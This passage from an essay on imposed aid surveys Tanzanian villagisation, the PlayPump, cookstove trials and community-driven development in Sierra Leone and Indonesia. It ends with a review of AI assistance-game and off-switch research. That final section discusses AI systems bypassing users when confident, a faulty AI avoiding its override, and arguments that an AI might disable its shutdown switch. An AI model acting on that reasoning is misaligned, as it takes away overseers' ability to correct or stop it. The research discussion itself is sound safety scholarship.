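By the end of 1976, more than 80% of rural Tanzanians lived in registered villages. Most people had moved less than eight kilometres, and violent resistance was rare. Several regions had severe droughts between 1974 and 1976, and hunger made the government's task easier. The political scientist Göran Hydén called the drought a "blessing in disguise" for the state. Carlitz and colleagues note that officials used relief supplies to draw people into the villages. Few hungry families would turn down food, even if they had to move to get it.

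The government mostly left the prosperous regions of Kilimanjaro and West Lake alone. Many farmers there already lived in large villages and grew export crops that the state needed for revenue. People from these regions also held more than their share of government jobs.

### Farming, food and schools

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which DeLong summarises, the American political scientist James Scott described how resettlement affected farming. Officials placed villages along roads, sometimes on poor soil or on land that didn't suit the crops people knew. Farmers who lived far from their fields, some of them eight kilometres away, could not watch for animals and pests. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and cattle disease, and herders who had to keep their animals near one village soon damaged the pasture.

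Some losses were permanent. Many families in Mtwara made their living from cashew trees, which they couldn't take with them. One man told Lal that the move "made us poor; our plans and expectations were destroyed". A group of villagers received fertiliser that, by one man's account, nobody knew how to use.

After the resettlement, farm output fell in many places and rose slightly in only a few, according to the United Nations University. Lal describes repeated crop failures and rising food imports. How much of this the villages caused is disputed. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have hurt any poor country that imported its fuel. World prices for Tanzania's exports also affected what farmers grew. The economist Andrew Coulson argued that rainfall figures for the decade don't support the most obvious rival explanation, drought.

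Local droughts can ruin harvests without showing up much in a decade of national rainfall figures, so Coulson's objection doesn't settle the matter. Comparing districts won't easily settle it either. Carlitz and colleagues found that districts with less rain in 1976 ended up with more of their people in villages, so a poor harvest in a heavily resettled district could be due to the weather, resettlement or both.

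Schooling did expand. Only about 7% of people had completed any public education by 1967, while the 1978 census showed almost 90% enrolment. Comparing these figures exaggerates the change because they measure different things, and the government was expanding education everywhere. A 2012 thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, one of Carlitz's co-authors, provides a better test by comparing areas according to how extensively the government had resettled them. Decades later, the heavily resettled areas had better schooling and public services, but households there consumed less and saw more corruption. This is roughly what one would expect if Nyerere was right that resettlement would improve schooling but wrong that it would improve farming.

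There is less evidence on health. Some of the new villages got a clinic and a water supply, while others were still several miles from either when Lal visited in 2008. But women told her they had felt unsafe living alone by their fields while their husbands worked elsewhere. In the village, they said, neighbours came if they shouted, a benefit that a survey of crop yields would not show.

Resettlement also changed what people thought of the state. Carlitz and colleagues found that people who were of primary school age during ujamaa in the most heavily resettled districts later identified more strongly as Tanzanian and were more willing to accept one-party rule. The likely cause was political education in the village schools, since older people who were resettled but didn't attend these schools showed no such difference.

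In 1982 the government repealed the law behind the villages. By then a war with Uganda had cost it more than $500 million, and rising American interest rates had made its debts much more expensive, so the repeal doesn't prove that officials had accepted they were wrong about farming. Some people tried to return to their old land, though others might already have been living there. Four decades later, *Operation Vijiji and its Aftermath* (2022) traced land disputes in one northern district to the resettlement and the nationalisation of land.

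### Scott's explanation and its critics

Scott thought that the worst state-run schemes of the twentieth century had four things in common. Officials worked from a simplified picture of society, such as a map or a register. They were very confident that science and planning could improve on what they saw. The state was strong enough to impose the plan, and the people affected were too weak to resist it. Disaster requires all four conditions. Simplified plans are common and mostly harmless, because somebody objects and the planners adjust.

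The explanation fits Tanzanian farming well. Someone choosing a site from a road map can't see which slope holds water in a dry year, and the farmers who knew couldn't stop him. *Operation Vijiji and Local Ecological Consciousness* (2007) argues that officials in one highland area also ignored local beliefs about the land, a factor most accounts of the failure leave out. Nyerere expected disagreement. He thought it might be necessary to make farmers grow a particular crop "until they realize that this brings them a more secure living". In Dworkin's terms this is weak paternalism, because Nyerere shared the farmers' aim of a secure living and claimed only to know a better way to achieve it, though the harvests suggest he often didn't.

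DeLong accepts the argument but points out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made it decades earlier. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, who could not write much of it down for a planner.

Lal's objection is more damaging. She argues that Scott treats ujamaa as another case of a powerful state imposing order on its citizens, when the state in Mtwara was short of money, vehicles and passable roads. Its policy also kept changing. Officials told villagers to rely on themselves but promised them services. In 1972 people from the region wrote to a national newspaper complaining that the government neglected them. Some of the old people she met remembered the period as theft and destruction, but others missed a government that had at least seemed to care about them, and one man said Nyerere's speeches still made him want to cry.

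Scott did recognise that the Tanzanian state was fairly weak, and he thought this had limited the damage because farmers could run away, smuggle or stall. But if the state was weak and its plan kept changing, the trouble can't all have come from a rigid plan. Much of it seems to have come from haste, as local officials were under orders to meet a target by 1976 but had not been told how.

### A roundabout that pumps water

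The PlayPump was a much smaller failure, and nobody used force. Trevor Field, a British advertising executive living in South Africa, licensed the design in 1994. Children spin a roundabout, which pumps water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank on a tower, and billboards on the tank pay for repairs. Field says in Stanford Biodesign's *PlayPumps* that he was motivated by seeing how much time women lost to fetching water and by noticing that rural schools had no playground equipment.

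The PlayPump won a World Bank prize in 2000. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then the US First Lady, announced $16.4 million for it from two US government bodies and two foundations. The charity PlayPumps International planned to install 4,000 by 2010 and reach up to 10 million people, or 2,500 per pump.

According to OilfieldWiki's *Roundabout PlayPump*, the Guardian calculated that children would have to play for 27 hours a day to meet that target. The same page offers the defence that a PlayPump is only meant to supply each child with two litres of drinking water. The maker rated the pump at 1,400 litres an hour. But UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) reports that people in Mozambique said filling the tank took about four hours, which is only 625 litres an hour.

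| Users and daily need | Hours of play at 1,400 litres an hour | Hours of play at 625 litres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 people, 15 litres each | 27 | 60 |
| 2,500 people, 2 litres each | 3.6 | 8 |
| School of 300, 2 litres each | 0.4 | 1 |

Using 15 litres per person a day, a common minimum in emergencies, produces the Guardian's figure. A school of 300 could get its drinking water from no more than an hour of play. The pump could not realistically supply a village of 2,500, because pumping even a minimal ration of drinking water would take most of the daylight hours at the slower rate.

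Because the PlayPump had to lift water, it didn't keep spinning by itself like an ordinary playground roundabout, and children tired quickly. When they weren't around, women had to turn it. All the women UNICEF interviewed in Zambia disliked this, and in one place adults paid children to play on it. Some women in Mozambique were embarrassed when strangers on the road saw them pushing a roundabout for no obvious reason. Children fell off and hurt themselves, and some children and women vomited from the spinning.

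Many of these villages had a hand pump until the PlayPump arrived. PlayPumps International mostly used existing boreholes instead of drilling new ones, and the crew had to take out the old pump to fit theirs. In principle they chose only boreholes where the pump was missing, broken or in poor condition. But the charity wanted to install at least 100 in one area, enough to keep a repair team busy, and some countries didn't have 100 suitable boreholes close together. UNICEF warned that this would lead to bad choices of site, and found that it already had in Zambia. At 63% of the sites it visited there, users said that nobody had properly consulted them or offered them a choice, and that they had preferred the hand pump. (The Zambian percentages would all fit a sample of just eight sites, so the exact figure means little.)

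Users also had no control over repairs. They were supposed to contact the company in South Africa, but three-quarters of the Zambian pumps displayed no contact details, and one school had waited five months for someone to fix a tap. Each PlayPump cost about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier, and people in the water sector told UNICEF that the money would have paid for several boreholes with hand pumps.

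UNICEF saw some value in the device. It broke down less often than hand pumps, its water was less likely to become contaminated, and about 60% of the communities visited in Mozambique said that repair teams came promptly. UNICEF recommended installing it only at schools and similar institutions, and only on boreholes that had never had another pump, unless the users asked for it. An expert quoted in Elrha's *PlayPump* took much the same view.

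The backers took longer to accept this. *The PlayPump* (2010), from Columbia University's Earth Institute, reports that by 2010 even the strongest of them had admitted that the planned expansion was unrealistic, and PlayPumps International had closed. In a blog post quoted by The World (2013), the backers argued that charities hide their mistakes because people tolerate fewer from them than from business or government. That's partly fair, but the backers had the UNICEF report in 2007. The South African organisation carried on, and *Why Clean Water Matters*, from Roundabout Water Solutions, reports 18 new PlayPumps in 2018, all at rural schools.

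### Stoves that people stopped using

In India, people who received an unsuitable product could stop using it. Smoke from indoor cooking fires damages people's lungs, and laboratory tests had shown that a cheap improved stove produced less smoke and needed less fuel. In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) tested the stove in a randomized trial in rural Orissa and followed households for four years. The researchers found that people breathed in less smoke at first, but the improvement was gone by the second year. Their health never measurably improved, and they didn't use less fuel.

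The laboratory tests accurately measured how the stove performed when people used it properly and kept it in repair, but most households did neither for long. Hanna and colleagues conclude that people placed a low value on the stove.

Many of the Kenyans who didn't buy chlorine used it once it was free and close at hand. A stove takes more effort, because its owner has to change how she cooks every day and maintain it. If she won't, the health benefits shown in a laboratory don't matter. Her refusal shows that she didn't think this stove was worth the trouble, not that she was indifferent to smoke.

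### Refusing, paying and going back

Imposed help did more harm where it was harder to refuse, as one would expect, since people who can refuse usually do so before they lose much. The Indian cook could return to her old fire without asking anyone. A Zambian village couldn't go back to its hand pump once a crew had taken it away, and a single family had even less say because everyone shared the borehole. A farmer in Mtwara who refused to move in 1974 could expect a visit from the militia.

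In all three cases, the people who chose the help didn't have to live with it. Donors lost money on the PlayPump, but the women who had to push it lost a pump they preferred. Tanzanian officials didn't lose their own farms. The regions with the most influence in the civil service largely escaped resettlement, which suggests that the officials had some idea of the harm it would do.

How soon a failure was noticed depended on who was looking. Anyone who tried to fill a bucket at a PlayPump would have noticed the problem on the first day, but it wasn't reported until UNICEF visited, and the main funders took about three more years to give up. In Tanzania the farmers knew within a season or two, while officials could blame the weather. The stoves are a harder case, because researchers would have reported a success if their trial had ended after a year. People may have known they were using their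 stoves less, but they couldn't have measured the smoke in their own lungs, so the researchers learned something the recipients could not easily have told them.

A village can get a hand pump back if someone pays for it, but replacing a cashew grove takes years even if land is available, and by 1982 it often wasn't. Tanzania had also replaced its chiefs with elected village governments, a change many people would not have wanted to undo.

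### Famous failures are not a sample

Scott chose his cases because they had gone badly, so they can't show how often imposed plans fail. A book about ten disasters would read the same whether ten or ninety of a hundred plans had failed. DeLong asks why Scott opens with German foresters, whose neat rows of spruce eventually sickened, rather than English farmers, who worked out by systematic experiment how to rotate crops and keep the soil fertile.

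Testing whether ignoring local knowledge causes failure would require counting the schemes that ignored it and worked, and there are some. Scott accepted that state campaigns against epidemics had done lasting good, and engineers can chlorinate a city's water without knowing much about its inhabitants. The PlayPump probably became famous because a First Lady had promoted it and because the idea of a roundabout that pumps water appealed to journalists, first as a success and then as a failure. An ordinary pump that breaks after two years gets no such attention, so the famous cases may also make failure look rarer and more spectacular than it is.

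Comparisons within one programme are better evidence than the famous cases. Osafo-Kwaako compared Tanzanian areas with more and less resettlement, and Hanna and colleagues chose their stove before anyone knew how the trial would turn out. The famous cases can show how help goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Easterly and Sachs on planning

William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, made the general case against planned aid in *The White Man's Burden* (2006). In a passage reproduced in SEED-SCALE's *A Critique of Development Approaches*, he complains that the West had spent $2.3 trillion on foreign aid over five decades without getting twelve-cent malaria medicines to children or four-dollar bed nets to poor families. Easterly wrote that "the right plan is to have no plan". He blamed "planners", who set grand goals from far away and don't answer to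 the people they are supposed to help. He preferred "searchers", who try something small, find out whether anyone wants it and adjust.

His main target was Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who wanted rich countries to double their aid to Africa. Sachs replied in *How to help the poor*, a review of the book. He agreed that aid agencies have to search for what works. But he had long argued that many remedies, including nets, were already known to work, and that poor countries lacked the money and organisation to deliver them to everyone.

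Easterly's own complaint supports Sachs's case here. Outsiders think poor families should have nets and malaria medicines, and getting them to every village takes a budget, a supply chain and a plan. One of the searchers Easterly admired was a charity in Malawi that sold nets to mothers at clinics for about 50 cents, but a similar fee put most women off in Cohen and Dupas's Kenyan trial.

But that result came from a small search, so Easterly was right about how to find out what works. The two men were partly arguing about different problems. Nets do much the same job in any malarial village, so a planner can order millions once a few trials have shown that people use them. Where to put a farm depends on the slope, the soil and who will watch the crops, so Nyerere could not have learned the answer for one district from a trial in another. A few months of trials at a handful of sites would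 have shown that the PlayPump suited schools but not villages, if anyone had asked the women before ordering 4,000.

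## Letting communities decide in Sierra Leone and Indonesia

Robert Chambers, a British development scholar, spent decades urging aid workers to ask people first, which the PlayPump's backers had not done. In *Rural Development: Putting the Last First* (1983), he described how officials and researchers learn about poverty on short trips from the city. They travel in the dry season, when the roads are passable and fewer people are hungry or ill. They stay close to paved roads and talk mostly to men and the better-off, so they rarely meet the poorest people.

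Chambers wanted villagers to do the analysis themselves. He helped develop participatory rural appraisal, a set of methods in which villagers draw maps of their land on the ground or use piles of seeds to show which months food runs short. The outsider mostly watches and listens. These methods put Mill's argument about knowledge into practice, but Chambers also wanted outsiders to hand over some of their power.

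His critics doubted that they had. In *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), a collection of essays edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, the anthropologist David Mosse described a farming project in western India where villagers learned what the project could offer and asked for that, so staff could present their own plan as the villagers' wishes. Other essays looked at power within the village, where a tenant may not want to contradict his landlord in front of neighbours. Cooke added that a group can agree on something none of its members wants, because each thinks the others want it. In all these cases the record shows consent to a decision that somebody else made or that nobody wanted. That makes the criticism hard to check, since the minutes of a meeting where villagers obeyed the chief may look just like those of one where they reached agreement.

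### Information, a veto or the budget

"Participation" can also mean very different amounts of power. Suppose the sister who worries about her brother's diet decides to involve him. If she asks what he likes and then does the shopping herself, he supplies information. If she lets him cross things off her list, he has a veto. If she hands him the $50, he controls the budget.

Giving the helper information is useful only if the helper acts on it, and the people being helped can't force that. A veto protects them from the helper's worst mistakes, and a Zambian village with a veto could have kept its hand pump. But people who can only say no must take what is offered or go without, and a poor village will rarely refuse a free latrine because it would have preferred a well. Only control of the budget lets people choose something the helper never thought of. It also lets them ignore what the helper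 knows, which matters if the helper is right about chlorine.

Unlike one person, a village can only use a veto or spend a budget through a chief, a committee or a vote, so it matters who within the village has the power.

### Grants and committees in Sierra Leone

In rural Sierra Leone, the chief has usually made decisions for the community. Paramount chiefs come from hereditary ruling families, serve for life and have considerable control over land, labour and the local courts. In much of the country women cannot become chiefs, and young men have little say. Some scholars think anger at heavy-handed chiefs helped cause the civil war of 1991 to 2002. After the war, the government used World Bank money to start GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), which gave villages grants and tried to make their decisions more democratic.

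Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), report a trial in 236 villages, half of which joined GoBifo by lottery. Each village that joined received $4,667 in instalments, or about $100 per household. In return, it had to set up a development committee and write a plan. One of the three signatories to the village's bank account had to be a woman, and GoBifo released each instalment only after the village showed that it had included people such as women and adults under 35. Facilitators visited about once a week and spent roughly six months in total in each village over three and a half years. GoBifo spent about as much on training, facilitation and oversight as on the grants.

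The villages therefore controlled a budget, though their plans needed approval from district councils. They used the money to build latrines and community centres, repair schools, buy seed and goats, and pay for training in trades such as carpentry and soap making. Little money seems to have gone missing. Villagers confirmed 86.5% of the 273 payments that researchers checked from the project's accounts.

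"Better institutions" can mean many things, and the researchers had 334 outcomes to look at, some of which were bound to improve by chance. They therefore agreed on a list of hypotheses with GoBifo's staff in 2005, before the project began, and archived a full plan with 11 hypotheses in 2009, before analysing the results. They later added a twelfth, on whether GoBifo had done what it set out to do, using outcomes already in the plan.

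| Outcome in 2009 | Comparison villages | GoBifo villages |
|---|---|---|
| Had a development committee | 46% | 86% |
| Had a village bank account | 8% | 79% |
| Had a working latrine | 46% | 67% |
| Had a working midwife post | 8% | 25% |
| Used the building vouchers described below | 54% | 52% |
| Women who spoke at the meeting described below | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Three of the hypotheses concerned the project itself, public facilities and the local economy, and the evidence supported all three. GoBifo villages had about 30% more small traders, and households there owned more. The average gain across these outcomes was 0.30 standard deviations. The other nine hypotheses concerned how villagers made decisions, worked together and treated one another. The average effect on those outcomes was 0.03 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an effect above about 0.07.

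The researchers also watched what villages did once the grants were spent. They gave every village six vouchers, each worth about $17 in building materials if the village added $33 of its own. A village could have resold the materials at a profit, so using the vouchers always made sense, but it had to organise a collection first. GoBifo villages were no better at doing this than other villages. Researchers also offered each village a choice of salt or batteries as a small gift and watched how people chose. In two villages the chief decided in less than a minute. About 25 women came to a typical meeting and two of them spoke, whether or not the village had taken part in GoBifo.

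Women did gain a somewhat larger role within the project, serving as treasurers of 57% of the committees in GoBifo villages, compared with 31% in the other villages. But in both groups of villages, about 88% of the committees' chairs were men, and about half were chiefs or elders.

This supports the critics' view that local elites can run a participatory project much as they ran things before, but it gives less support to the fear that they will keep the benefits. Researchers gave each village a tarpaulin and came back unannounced five months later. Most villages had used it for something public, such as drying rice, and fewer than 3% had used it to patch one person's roof. The researchers had handed it over in front of everyone, which may have made it harder for one person to take.

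No village received the grant without the meetings, so the trial can't show whether the facilitators helped get latrines built, or whether villages would have done better with twice the money and no facilitators.

Casey and her colleagues showed how easily selective reporting could have changed the story about GoBifo. To make it look harmful, they picked out findings that people in GoBifo villages were less likely to have voted in local elections or to say that everyone had an equal say over the tarpaulin. They then picked out others that made it look successful, such as more villages keeping minutes of meetings and more people agreeing that the young can be good leaders. BITSS's *A pre-analysis plan example* notes that a World Bank study of GoBifo with no registered plan found more positive effects, though nobody can tell whether selective reporting was the reason.

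### Eleven years after the launch

Institutions may change slowly, so the researchers went back in 2016. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) found that GoBifo villages were still ahead on facilities and trade by 0.20 standard deviations, about two-thirds of the earlier gain. That is a good record for aid. An earlier version of the paper, *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021), compares it with wells that a European donor built in Kenya, nearly half of which had stopped working within a decade.

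In 2016 the effect on institutions was 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small but probably not zero. This estimate is less certain than it looks, because the researchers questioned local leaders instead of repeating the household survey, and because about half of the GoBifo villages had received a further $1,300 and some staff had stayed on. When researchers again watched village meetings, they found no overall difference in how people took part. There is weak evidence that GoBifo villages did slightly more to organise against Ebola in 2014, though they knew no more about the disease. Other economists who reanalysed the 2009 data with a more sensitive method found some early effects on institutions, so it is a little too strong to say that nothing changed. Trials of similar programmes in Afghanistan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo have also mostly found little change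 in how communities make decisions.

Before anyone analysed the 2016 data, Casey and colleagues asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25 standard deviations, four times the actual effect. The experts also predicted how many villages would enter a competition for $2,500 grants, which required a fairly technical three-page proposal. Their average guess was 42%, and one thought the grants were too small for villages to bother. But 98% entered, more than any expert had predicted. Outsiders had misjudged what villagers were willing to do, as Chambers might have expected.

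### Voting on projects in Indonesia

GoBifo barely changed who spoke or decided, so it can't show what happens when many more people do, but an experiment in Indonesia can. The Kecamatan Development Program, a government scheme funded by a World Bank loan, worked in about 15,000 villages a year. Each village proposed two small projects, such as a road or a water supply, and women alone chose one of them. Villages normally chose both projects at meetings, which about 48 people attended in a typical village of 2,200. Most attendees were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups.

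Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 17 of 49 villages to hold a vote instead, using ballots with a picture of each project. Turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of those eligible. In both groups, the list of options came from small meetings in each hamlet, so the groups differed only in how they made the final choice.

Voting made almost no difference to the kind of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings. Voting changed the women's projects more. It moved them to poorer hamlets, but also towards the types of project that village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that leaders had more influence over what poor hamlets put on the list, and that poor women then voted for whichever project was closest. Villagers told him they would rather have a second-best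 project in their own hamlet than their favourite project somewhere too far away to use.

However, people were much more satisfied in villages that voted than in villages that held meetings. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme was 13 points higher. More people could say what their village had chosen, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or materials was 17 points higher.

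Some of these people may have been happier because the vote gave them a better project. Olken checked this by comparing people whose villages had chosen similar projects, taking into account the type of project, whether it was in their own hamlet and whether it was their favourite. Voting still had about three-quarters of its effect on whether the project matched people's wishes. Satisfaction also rose among the people who had gained a vote. Both men and women were happier with the general project, but only women were clearly happier with the women's project. Opinions of the village head and the president did not change, so voting had not just put people in a good mood.

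This is some of the best evidence that people value being asked, apart from what they get, and Mill's point about running one's own life seems to extend to running a village. The value of being asked may also explain why Kenyans who happened to get the aid they preferred felt no more autonomous. A lottery had chosen for them, whereas the Indonesians had taken part in their choice.

The evidence has limits. Olken interviewed only five people per village, before anything was built. The villages also did not control the budget. A forum of representatives from all the villages in the area later chose which proposals to fund and funded only about a quarter, so the proposal that villagers were pleased with usually went unfunded. Some villagers may also have been pleased because of side deals. One village head got a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby later for a road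 for the first hamlet. People in villages that voted were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them, though hardly anyone reported being offered anything in return.

The result should also worry anyone who runs such programmes. If people are happier with the same road because they voted for it, an agency that controls the list of options can raise satisfaction without giving up anything it cares about. Cooke and Kothari's contributors feared this. A satisfaction survey can't show whether villagers are satisfied because they got what they wanted or because they enjoyed being asked.

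### Who speaks for the village

In *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed the wider evidence on these programmes for the World Bank, which had paid for many of them. They found that people who take part tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than those who don't, and are more likely to be male. Elites capture more of the benefits in places that are poor, remote or very unequal, which are often the places donors most want to reach.

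Mansuri and Rao distinguish participation that local activists build for themselves from participation that a donor organises through a project. Donors mostly fund the second kind, and a donor with a three-year budget has little time to change who holds power in a village. Mansuri and Rao also conclude that such projects can't make up for a weak state and need strong support from central government. An earlier road-building experiment in the same Indonesian programme supports that conclusion. Casey and colleagues report that government audits reduced corruption more than getting villagers to attend meetings where officials accounted for the money.

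Giving excluded groups formal power seems to do more than encouraging them to take part. India reserves some seats on village councils for women and disadvantaged castes, and the councils control budgets. Studies there found that spending moved towards what those groups wanted and that voters became less biased against female candidates. GoBifo required women to attend and to sign, but it did not change the chiefs' authority.

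Even a fair vote leaves some people with a result they opposed. A mother who distrusts a free bed net can leave it unused, whatever her neighbours think, but a woman who wanted a well can't opt out once her village has spent its grant on a community centre.

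## An AI that infers a goal and acts on it

Villagers in Sierra Leone and Indonesia could tell the programme what they wanted in a written plan or a vote. People often give an AI assistant much less information, perhaps a one-line request, and leave it to work out the rest. A designer could try to write the goal down in full, but this is surprisingly hard. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for all the dirt it picks up can earn the most by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again.

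In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed leaving the goal unspecified and having the AI estimate it from what the person does, a process called goal inference.

### The assistance game

Their proposal is a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players get the same score, which depends on what the person values, but only she knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each goal she might have and updates these probabilities as it watches her. It doesn't adopt her goals as its own. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

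The person and the robot share a score, so she gains by teaching it what she prefers. Suppose she makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she considered only her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then estimate that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

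This works only if the robot takes into account that she may be teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from her action depends on what she would have done with a different goal.

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the system AssistanceZero with the first method that scales. AssistanceZero helped people in the building game Minecraft, where they could have more than 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies people whose preferences change from one round to the next.

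This kind of AI tries to deliver the outcomes the person would have chosen. Whether it leaves her a choice depends on what it does when she might object.

### Acting or asking

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers asked whether doubt about the goal would change this. Their AI can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the AI off.

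Suppose the AI estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI asks and she never errs, she approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

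0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the AI is 95% confident, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so asking is better only if e is below 0.05.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 2% of the time | Asking wins if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
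| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.8 | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 1% of the time |

The last column equals the AI's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the AI asks her only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. It therefore becomes less willing to defer to her choice as it grows more confident.

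Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never does worse by asking a person who never errs than by acting without asking. But the advantage of asking shrinks from 4 points when the AI is 60% confident that its action is right to 0.1 when it is 99% confident, so even a slight downside to interrupting the person could make acting the better choice. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that the AI may stop deferring if feedback has a downside, if the person sometimes errs, or if the two interact more than once.

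Whether an assistant should ask before acting depends on how much a mistake would lose as well as how likely it is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. Its estimates of what the booking is worth to her are spread evenly from −10 to +90. A hotel she likes is therefore worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so a mistaken refusal loses much more than a mistaken approval. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. People often misstate what they want, sometimes even to themselves, so the chance could easily exceed that.

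An AI may have good reason to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person makes mistakes, a robot that correctly estimates her goal from her orders will serve her better than one that always obeys. As the robot learns her goal, it obeys less often, until it follows only her correct orders.

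An AI may also know things the person doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The code works on either the old or the new version of her operating system. Only she knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

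| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result is mild, and asks only about new-version code. The best plan bypasses her half the time even though she makes no mistakes. If the assistant could tell her everything it knew about the code, it could leave every decision to her at no loss. But Garber and colleagues also found cases where allowing a limited amount of communication makes the best plan less deferential.

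Designers can't fix this by keeping the AI permanently unsure. An AI that is uncertain about everything has little basis for choosing which actions to propose, and the resulting loss grows with the number of actions available.

In these calculations, the only reason for the AI to ask is that the person may know something it doesn't. This is Mill's first argument for letting people choose, and it also weakens when the helper knows better. His other argument, that running one's own life has value in itself, doesn't affect the score unless a designer includes that value. If being asked were worth 1 point to the person, asking would score higher even in the last row of the table, by 10.7 to 9.8 with a 2% error rate. But the AI would then have to estimate that value too, and could get it wrong.

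### When the AI is wrong about the person

Every figure in the table is the AI's own estimate. If the AI is 99% confident but right only 60% of the time, it will act when it should have asked.

A robot can go wrong when its model of a user omits something she cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes cleanliness and speed but not noise. The user tells it to use the slow, quiet setting because a baby is asleep. The model contains no reason to prefer that setting, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, which did much less harm.

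They suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether each one, taken on its own, makes sense under its model. A robot with a good model would nearly always follow a first order. If too many orders don't make sense under the model, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing from the model and did no harm when they weren't.

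A programming error can be harder to catch. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines an AI choosing between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half. In one AI in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the AI calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. It prefers the risky plan for every user, so telling it to stop makes no difference. An AI with this error is paired with a user the plan harms in 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 2.5, which is more than the best possible result could bring.

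Carey found that an override forcing the AI to shut down on command makes the game once again worth playing, with an average gain of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid situations where the override works if it can. Carey concludes that people need a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code rather than on the AI's whole model of human values being right.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raises a more general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that, instead of letting people switch it off, an AI unsure of its goal would do better to avoid shutdown, learn all it can about what people want, and then act on that. If it can foresee that it will eventually stop deferring, it has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this problem. In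 their game, the person's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information, and they warned that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes replies by Stuart Russell, one of the assistance game's inventors. Russell said that an AI should never become certain of a terrible goal unless its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. While it remained uncertain, it would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that if its goal ended up slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

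Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking before it is certain if it expects that learning more wouldn't be worthwhile. He thinks any learning rule people can write today would leave the AI far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten observes that the disagreement is mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Milli and Carey show that this can happen in simple games, though their examples don't show how likely it is in a real system. Russell may be right that a well-designed AI would usually learn enough. But people most need an off switch when the design has gone wrong, which is also when an AI is most likely to be confident for bad reasons. A switch that works only while the AI is uncertain is therefore a poor last defence.

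### Penalising lost options

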